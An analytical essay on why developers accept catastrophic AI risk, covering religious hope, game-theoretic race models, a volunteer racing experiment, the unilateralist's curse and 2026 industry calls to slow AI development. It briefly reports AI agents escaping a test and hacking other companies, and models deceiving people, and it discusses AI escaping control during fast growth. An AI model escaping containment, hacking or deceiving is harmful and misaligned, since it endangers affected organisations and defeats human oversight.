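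The anthropologist Beth Singler spent time with transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, and with people who discuss superintelligence online. In a 2019 article, she described hope at a transhumanist event and the distress of people who were convinced AI would destroy humanity.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a more political argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres use the movements' writings, members and donors to argue that these movements gave rise to the race to build artificial general intelligence and inherited some of their ideals from 20th-century eugenics. They want companies to build limited systems for specific purposes instead, because engineers can test those properly.

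Most of this evidence concerns what people believe and where they got those beliefs, and hardly any concerns the risks they would take. One exception is Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher whom Geraci discusses. De Garis expected a war over godlike machines to kill billions of people. He wrote that the prospect of building such machines filled him with religious awe, and that this drove him to continue despite the horrors that might follow. This is a clear case of hope increasing the risk someone will accept, but it involves only one person.

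Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" and was content for them to take humanity's place. Someone who agrees with him can accept a higher chance of extinction without having a greater appetite for risk, because they count some kinds of extinction as a fairly good result. In the earlier example, with success worth 10, the status quo 6 and extinction 0, the break-even probability of extinction was 40%. If extinction would leave behind machines whose lives are worth 5, that probability doubles to 80%. If those machines' lives are worth 6 or more, no risk of extinction is too high.

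We don't know how common such views are. Noble and Geraci naturally quoted the technologists who sounded most religious, and people who write popular books about the future are not typical engineers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave an extremely good outcome a probability of only 10%, which is far from certainty. Company founders may be more fervent than the average researcher, but the survey did not examine them separately.

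Defenders of AI forecasts correctly reply that a resemblance to religion does not make a prediction false. A nuclear war would look much like the Book of Revelation, but the danger of one depends on missiles and politics. To show that a forecast of superintelligence is wrong, critics have to find a mistake in the forecast itself.

The defenders also say that AI forecasts rest on trends anyone can check, such as how much computing power companies use and which tasks their systems can do, while Nongqawuse's followers had no such evidence. Some of the researchers' failed forecasts have also been too cautious, such as those about AI solving famous mathematical problems. This reply works well for predictions about what AI will be able to do, but less well for predictions about what happens afterwards. No trend shows whether a superintelligence would cure every disease or kill everyone, so hope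 and fear can influence that part of the forecast far more.

The religious pattern also fits the people who warn about AI at least as well as it fits those who long for it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who predict extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, also expect a sudden, total change that will affect everybody. Gebru and Torres accept this and count both camps as one movement. If millenarian thinking distorts judgment, it could lead some people to exaggerate the danger just as it leads others to play it down. Calling superintelligence a religion therefore gives us no reason to raise or lower our estimate of the risk.

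Little of the survey evidence on religion comes from AI researchers, and one result suggests that findings from the public may not apply to them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that more religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating or banning AI that could have conscious experiences, while more religious AI researchers were more likely to say that governments should encourage its development. These findings concern conscious machines and ordinary religious faith, not extinction and utopia.

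## Does a larger prize make a race more dangerous?

Nearly everyone in the earlier examples decides alone how much risk to take. But AI companies have rivals, and if one company waits for safer methods, another may build superintelligence first. Whether larger expected benefits make this race more dangerous depends on who would receive them. A cure for cancer would be part of the shared prize, the benefits everyone receives no matter who builds the technology first. Profit, fame and military power would go mainly to the first developer and make up the winner's prize.

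### Two equal developers

The numbers in this example are invented. Two equally capable developers are racing to build superintelligence. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe, which is worth zero to both. Either could cut corners, for example by skipping safety tests. Against a careful rival, this would raise a developer's chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4 but also raise the risk of catastrophe to 10%.

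Let S be the value of the shared prize and R the value of the winner's prize. Being careful is worth 0.95 × (S + R/2), and cutting corners is worth 0.90 × (S + 3R/4). Cutting corners therefore changes the developer's expected value by

0.2R − 0.05S.

Cutting corners is worthwhile only if the winner's prize, R, is more than a quarter of the shared prize, S. Doubling both prizes doubles the gain and the loss from cutting corners, so it doesn't change the developer's choice. Increasing only the winner's prize favours cutting corners, while increasing only the shared prize favours care, because the developer would receive the shared prize even after losing the race, as long as nobody causes a catastrophe.

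Suppose the shared prize is worth 8 and the winner's prize 4, so success is worth an average of 10 to each developer. Suppose also that if both cut corners, their chances of winning are equal again and the risk rises to 15%. The table shows what one developer can expect.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Developer cuts corners | 9.9 | 8.5 |

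Each side gains 0.4 by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut corners and get 8.5 each, although they would have got 9.5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the shared prize were worth 9.5 and the winner's prize only 1, success would still be worth 10 on average, but both developers would be careful and the risk would stay at 5%. The risk can therefore differ threefold between two races even when the developers in both expect success to be worth the same. The hope of curing everyone gives a developer a reason to be careful that the hope of dominating the market does not.

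### Skill, hostility and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of a race between any number of teams to build AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

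A team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3, the difference between the two. It beats a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.8, which scores 0.1, but it has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much teams differ in capability. When μ is large, skipping precautions seldom changes who wins, but when it is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more capable one.

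A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the terms used above, the shared prize is 1 − e and the winner's prize is e. The two always add up to 1, so this model can show the effect of changing the split, but not the effect of changing the total.

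In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

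s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams are therefore safer when skill matters more, and less safe when they are more hostile or more numerous.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak. If every team's capability is public, the leader can take precautions when it is well ahead, but has to take risks to stay in front when the second team is close behind. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

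| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Doubling μ to 2 makes skill more important. For two fully hostile teams, the three figures then fall to 0%, 33% and 42%.

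These results are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that complete safety is always available, and nobody knows whether either assumption is true of superintelligence. The direction of each effect is more useful than its size. For example, more hostility between teams never makes the race in this model safer, whatever the teams know.

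The result about information is less secure. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager), public information about capabilities is less dangerous than private information, except when a small lead greatly improves a team's chance of winning. Rivals may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but they may drop their precautions to win if they learn that they are close. In the table above, public information is also safer than private information when hostility is moderate.

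### Are more rivals worse?

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that any player's can. Each player decides how powerful to make its technology. If the most powerful technology crosses an unknown threshold, everyone dies. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and more powerful technology gives a player a better chance of winning.

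In this model, being more careful than the most reckless player lowers a player's own chance of winning without reducing the danger. All the players therefore end up taking the same risk. The player who values winning most determines how large that risk is, even if the others value winning at almost nothing.

Polborn measures the prize against what people would lose in a catastrophe, which corresponds to dividing R by S. Suppose the keener of two players values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and a technology 10% more powerful than its rival wins 57% of the time. The lowest risk of catastrophe that the players can sustain is then 6.7%, and doubling the prize raises it to 12%. If the same 10% advantage wins 95% of the time, even the original prize leads to a 42% risk.

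Adding players makes this race safer. Going from two players to five lowers the risk from 6.7% to 4.5%, because taking slightly more risk is less likely to win the race against four rivals than against one. The risk is highest with two players, as long as no player values winning more than they fear catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion about the number of competing firms. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so artificial general intelligence arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

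The models give different results partly because they rest on different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. If only the winner's system is dangerous, a team with many rivals has little reason to be careful, because it will probably lose and its carelessness will then do no harm. If any team's system can kill everyone, each team still has a strong reason to be careful, however many rivals it has. Neither assumption clearly fits AI. A system that comes second could still escape its developer's control, unless the winner has by then found a way to stop it. The number of companies alone is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a race is.

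### Whether to build at all

So far, the developers in the illustration could choose only between a careful race and a careless one. If they can also choose not to build superintelligence, the total size of the prizes matters a great deal.

Suppose each developer values the status quo at 6 and both prizes are halved, so that S is 4 and R is 2. A developer who built carefully with no rival would get 0.95 × 6, or 5.7. That is less than the status quo is worth, so neither has a reason to start. If the prizes return to 8 and 4, building carefully with no rival is worth 11.4. Both developers then start, and both cut corners for the reasons given earlier. Doubling the prizes has raised the risk of catastrophe from zero to 15%, even though it did not make cutting corners more attractive once they were racing.

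A race can begin even with the smaller prizes. If one developer is already building carefully, the other can expect 3.8 from staying out (95% of the shared prize) and 4.75 from joining. It will join, although both would rather have kept the 6 they started with. This is a trust dilemma, in which each developer is happy to hold back as long as the other does but will race if it expects the other to.

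The size of the risk hardly affects the decision to join the race. If joining doesn't make catastrophe more likely, it adds half the winner's prize whenever there is no catastrophe, so it is worth doing whether the risk is 5% or 90%. Tan applies similar reasoning to the United States and China in *The Suicide Region*. Ruin would strike both countries, so it doesn't affect either one's choice between racing and waiting, and both deploy the technology early even though its expected value is negative.

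Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same trap among companies. Reaching artificial general intelligence has a positive expected value for firms until their number passes a critical level, after which the expected value is negative but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. It can also make the technology more dangerous when there are many firms, or safer when there are few, because they then have enough resources to work on safety as well as speed.

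Promises to hold back work best in a trust dilemma, where nobody wants to break them as long as the others keep theirs. A slightly larger winner's prize can give developers a reason to break them anyway. If R rises from 2 to 3 in the illustration, building alone is worth 6.65, which beats the status quo, so each developer would build even if it were sure that the other wouldn't. Building alone is also worth 6.65 if R stays at 2 and the shared prize, S, rises from 4 to 5. So although a larger shared prize makes developers more careful during a race, it also makes them more eager to start one.

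### Is winning worth having?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that governments face a trust dilemma over superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumptions behind the case for an American race against China: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They then try to show that these assumptions make racing self-defeating.

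If superintelligence could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The racing country could avoid an attack only if its rival did not understand the danger, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. The original assumptions rule out ignorance of the danger. A project on this scale would be very hard to hide, and a rival that expected to win would have to be close behind, so the racing country's own victory would be far from certain.

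A country that finishes anyway would gain a decisive advantage only if the AI's abilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise other countries could keep up. But developers are also most likely to lose control during very fast growth, and a system that could defeat a superpower's army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people enormous power at home, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive that.

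The argument works well against someone who wants to race purely for national security, but less well against a government that expects a decisive advantage and thinks its engineers can control the system and its enemies won't dare to attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

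*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the trust dilemma as one of four possible situations. Two countries each choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it much less, both race, especially when they are almost level. In between, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leading country may pause while the other races to overtake it.

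A smaller winner's advantage makes a joint pause easier to sustain, as in the other models. Roussel and colleagues also measure how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning safely, so a government that comes to expect twice as much from a safe victory would need to think catastrophe twice as bad to be equally deterred. The researchers based the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers, who were not asked to compare a race with a pause, so it is only a rough guess at the risk that racing adds.

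*The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which a country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for certain sizes of the gap between the two countries.

Fear of losing can also lead people to accept more risk, even if their hopes stay the same. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in an AI race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The warning compares this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Hendrycks was not recommending that level of risk, since he had earlier proposed a far lower limit.

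The break-even formula shows how easily this could happen. Suppose an official values her own country's success at 10, and believes that racing would guarantee victory and that the rival would otherwise build the technology safely. If she values the rival's success at 6, she will accept a risk of up to 40%. If she values it at only 2, she will accept up to 80%, even though her hopes for AI are the same. This makes the warning plausible, but it is still a prediction, and nobody has measured what risk officials would accept.

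### A race between volunteers

Models assume that people work out their best strategy, which they may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han report what happened when they paid volunteers to race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, after removing those who failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or could not be matched with a rival. The average age was 28, and 44% were South African. None had been selected for working on AI.

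Each volunteer played a company competing with one other company. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. Players also earned a small payment each round, in units worth two pence.

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
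| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race, but losers did not face this risk. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

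Two players who always chose safe would earn 59 units each over the nine rounds a race was expected to last. Two who always chose unsafe could expect 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, but 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. From the second round on, players in the 60% and 90% groups still chose unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the 10% group.

People did not play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data that they would. Each volunteer had earlier chosen one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss for 2 or 70. The researchers had expected this measure of attitude to risk to matter, but it didn't predict how people raced.

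The 10% group did play less safely than the other two, but the researchers added it later, after seeing that people were not behaving as expected. Its participants were also 69% South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The difference in safe play was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

Players in every group had a strong reason to take some risk, and doing so was more reasonable than the figures for constant unsafe play suggest. A single unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always chose safe. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, that choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback and had an expected payoff of about 99 units.

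The rival's previous choice mattered most. A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe had about a 70% chance if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round. This result held in every version of the main analysis that included the rival's previous choice.

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to about 57%. This difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, those who were behind were slightly less likely to choose unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these comparisons in advance, and they acknowledge that the results do not establish cause and effect.

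The experiment cannot show whether a larger prize makes people more reckless, because the prize was always 100 units. It also did not include a shared catastrophe, since a setback hurt only the winner. A follow-up could let one player's unsafe choices wipe out both players' earnings and vary the winner's prize and the shared prize separately. The illustration predicts that people would then take more risks as the winner's prize grew and fewer as the shared prize grew.

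### The most optimistic developer decides

A race can end badly even if no developer is hostile or greedy. Suppose five developers all want the best for humanity and agree that nobody should build superintelligence if the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. They study the evidence separately and estimate the risk at 5%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 35%. The average estimate is 20%, twice the agreed limit, but the developer who estimated 5% goes ahead and exposes everyone to the risk.

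The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody. The person most optimistic about the action decides whether it happens, and that person has often made the largest mistake. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI development may be subject to this curse, because even developers who are trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

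Suppose the true risk is unacceptable and each of the five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it acceptable. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so at least one goes ahead 41% of the time. With ten developers, this rises to 65%. If the original five had to decide by majority vote, they would go ahead by mistake less than 1% of the time.

The reckless player in Polborn's model has a similar influence for a different reason. That player may estimate the danger accurately but want to win enough to accept it, whereas the unilateralist has the same limit on acceptable risk as everyone else but underestimates the danger. In both cases, the field's average view matters less than that of its boldest member. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey is therefore a poor guide to how far a race will go. The lowest estimate and the highest acceptable risk among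 the few people able to build the technology would be more useful.

Skilled people can easily make this kind of mistake. Polborn points out that the first hydrogen bomb test to use dry fuel was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated. They had wrongly assumed that one ingredient, lithium-7, was almost inert.

Wishful thinking would make the curse worse. If hopes for a wonderful future raised each developer's chance of misjudging the risk from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of the five went ahead would rise from 41% to 67%. These figures assume that the developers make their mistakes independently, but people who read the same research and share the same hopes will tend to be wrong together. If they were always wrong together, the chance that any of them went ahead would fall back to 20%, but whenever one did, all five would, and a majority vote would not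 stop them.

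## Why do people who fear catastrophe keep building?

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that staff at Anthropic, which he had just left, knew the danger and were racing anyway, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Two days later his post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

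Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making such a decision alone (The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received his shares, and told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by talking up the company's value (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He still has shares in OpenAI.

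Some of the people who stayed agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

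Others had given similar figures before. Axios lists estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI (a 10% to 20% chance of extinction), and Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company (up to 20%). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That could include disasters that leave most people alive, so his figure isn't necessarily higher than the others. Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, points out in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that Amodei sounded calmer in a television interview that September. The interviewer asked whether AI could kill all humans, and Amodei's closest thing to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

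These figures are all estimated risks, and we can't infer the speakers' acceptable risks from them. Hubinger can put the chance of extinction above 10%, find that appalling, and still go to work if he thinks leaving would not lower it.

### The reasons they give

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei had already described a world transformed by AI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, partly to give people something inspiring to fight for, as he explains in *The Adolescence of Technology*. OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, made a similar case in its 2023 statement.

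Amodei seems to have entered the field out of hope, but his reasons for continuing are more complicated. By his own account, he was a biologist who turned to AI in 2014 to speed up medicine, and he understood the risks only afterwards.

Many developers believe that if they stopped, someone else would build the technology. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026), Marks wrote in September that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Amodei also fears authoritarian governments, which he thinks would get powerful AI first if companies in democracies gave it up.

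This belief could be partly wishful too. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's staff sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped to justify pushing ahead. A developer who badly wants to build superintelligence has a motive to think the technology is safe, and also to think rivals are reckless, because that makes continuing easier to justify.

Amodei mainly argues that a careful developer makes everyone safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says a successful company can spread good habits, because other companies can copy its safety methods and have to match its standards to hire the same people. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it could make the overall risk lower than if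 Anthropic did not exist.

By this argument, people can work on a technology even if they think it is far more dangerous than they would accept. Suppose a company's founders would accept a 2% chance of catastrophe in exchange for AI's benefits. They think the risk is 20% without their company and 15% with it. They can't get the risk down to 2%, but they think they can lower it by five percentage points, so they go ahead.

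But if the company's success also makes its rivals hurry, and this adds seven percentage points, the risk ends up at 22% and the founders should not have started the company. Amodei admits there is a tension, because a leading company has more influence over safety but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy. That is hard to check, since nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic in it, and its founders have obvious reasons to want to believe the strategy worked.

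Scott Alexander defended a related plan in the autumn of 2026, while arguing against SURA, a strategy in which AI developers stop unilaterally and raise awareness. As the software developer Vitalik Buterin describes Alexander's plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), companies that care about safety would build dangerous AI as far ahead of their rivals as possible, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before the others caught up. Buterin objects that this amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, because each side believes it is the good one and must therefore get there first.

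Amodei says his Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. Both accounts could be sincere, since a company's strategy may look different to someone training its models than to the person who wrote it.

Curiosity is harder to trace. Aaronson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, named curiosity as a reason to accept some risk, and de Garis wrote of religious awe. Neither runs an AI company, and we know little about how much curiosity matters to the people who do.

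Money is an easier motive to see. In *AI's Economic Reckoning*, Guggenheim (2026) described many OpenAI and Anthropic employees in July 2026 as soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires. Some employees of these companies fear that their executives will choose profits over safety. None of the executives quoted here gives money as a personal motive, but we would expect that whether or not it mattered to them. Standing is hard to separate from money. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible behaviour, so even looking careful helps the business.

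Public statements could understate or overstate how much developers fear catastrophe. Coxon said that executives tone down their fears in the press and express them in private. Critics think the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful and to attract rules that favour them. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports this charge but doubts it, because dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly worried for months. It would help to know what developers would do if their rivals slowed down too.

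### Would they slow down together?

If developers keep building only because they hope for AI's benefits, they should oppose even a slowdown that binds everyone, since it would only delay those benefits. They should welcome such a slowdown if they keep building because of competition.

Even very hopeful people can want to wait if research is making the technology safer quickly enough, as in Bostrom's timing model. The table allows for this.

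| Main reason for continuing | Back a slowdown for everyone? | Slow down alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits are worth the risk, and waiting adds little safety | No | No |
| The benefits are worth the risk, but waiting adds a lot of safety | Yes | Only if rivals would not simply take over |
| Rivals will build it anyway | Yes | No |
| A careful developer lowers the risk | Yes | Only if it keeps its influence |
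| Money and standing | Only if it protects their position | No |

Before the September episode, Anthropic had suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, Scientific American reported. Anthropic said all the leading companies would have to take part.

Support for a slowdown grew in July 2026, after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). OpenAI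 issued a statement of support, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

A developer could sign this request for pacing tools while planning to build at full speed for years, because having the tools doesn't oblige anyone to use them. The letter is therefore good evidence that many developers want the option of a coordinated slowdown, but weaker evidence that they wanted a slowdown when they signed.

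Amodei went further on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post. He wrote that companies must slow their advances in AI capabilities, and proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordinating among democracies, then seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours, and that Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, backed the general direction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also said he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Yet OpenAI had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

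At the end of November, Amodei outlined a law in Part 2. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and accept evaluators on their premises. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The government could block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They wanted companies to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold.

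This is roughly what we would expect if competition were making developers go faster than they would like. It is evidence that hope for the benefits is not the only thing setting the pace.

Hope may still explain why they build at all. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He does not say what probability of catastrophe would change its mind, so outsiders cannot tell from this promise when the company should stop.

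The clearest evidence that competition matters is the difference between two waiting periods in the same essay. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days. His hopes for AI and his estimate of its dangers are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. Competition probably explains much of it, but Amodei also calls the shorter wait an experiment and a first small step, so part of the difference may be caution about an untried rule.

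Häggström finds the 14-day wait almost laughable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before people lose the power to stop AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would delay that moment by only 84 days. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever their rivals do.

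Many employees are more worried than their companies' plans suggest. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. We don't know what share of employees holds these views, but the employees' disagreement shows that developers don't all accept the same level of risk.

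Some people at the companies would rather keep the most powerful models for internal use. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would not end the race, because companies could still use those models to build better ones. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### The case against slowing down

Waiting may also lead to more deaths. Bostrom hopes superintelligence could prevent most of the world's 170,000 daily deaths. If each of Häggström's six generations of AI had to wait 90 days instead of 14, the waits would total about 18 months, during which some 92 million people would die.

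About 1.1% of everyone alive would die during an 18-month delay. On the person-affecting view, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of killing everyone by more than about 1.1 percentage points. If that chance is 10%, researchers would have to remove about a ninth of the danger in 18 months. Under Bostrom's simplest timing model, the threshold would be about 3.7 points, because the model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the actual rate. On the impersonal view, a far smaller reduction would be enough.

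So the deaths are a strong argument against a pause that achieves nothing, but the argument becomes weak if the pause makes AI much safer. Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

Developers might pause too early. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too simple to reveal how dangerous AI might behave. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models deceive people and break into computer systems, so researchers could learn much more from them. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His change of mind fits Bostrom's advice to reach the capability quickly and pause afterwards, but it also suits his company, which spent the intervening three years building better models.

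The companies most worried about safety might be the only ones to pause, which would put the least careful developers in the lead. A treaty would have the same problem if one side could secretly break it, and Amodei acknowledges that it would be difficult to verify whether authoritarian governments were complying.

A sudden leap in capability might also follow the pause if companies stopped training large models but kept buying chips and improving their methods. Safety researchers would then have less time to study each new level than if progress had been steady.

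These objections are much stronger against some proposals than others. A slowdown by every leading company, checked by evaluators inside each one, would avoid much of the danger from reckless rivals, whereas one company's promise to stop forever would not. None of the objections shows that the present pace is right, and companies competing for customers and investors are very unlikely to have arrived at the safest pace by accident.

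### What support for a slowdown can hide

Asking for a slowdown carries little risk if nobody expects one to happen. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the response in Washington to the executives' September appeals as political intransigence. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws. A developer who privately wanted to go at full speed could have said everything Amodei and Altman said without losing anything.

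Besides adopting the 14-day wait, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but we would not expect a rise if shareholders thought the delay was expensive.

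A slowdown could also help whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but does not think the industry should regulate itself. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time for safety without giving up commercial advantage.

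David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, goes further and calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large companies can spread the cost of audits and risk assessments over one family of models, while the many businesses that adapt small models could not afford them.

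Sacks has a point about audits, whose costs fall most heavily on small companies if the law covers those companies. But Amodei is proposing rules for frontier AI, and the waiting period would restrict the leader most. A company with a much better model couldn't use it for its own research for two or three months, while rivals kept using their existing models to catch up. This would be an odd rule to choose if Amodei only wanted to protect Anthropic's lead.

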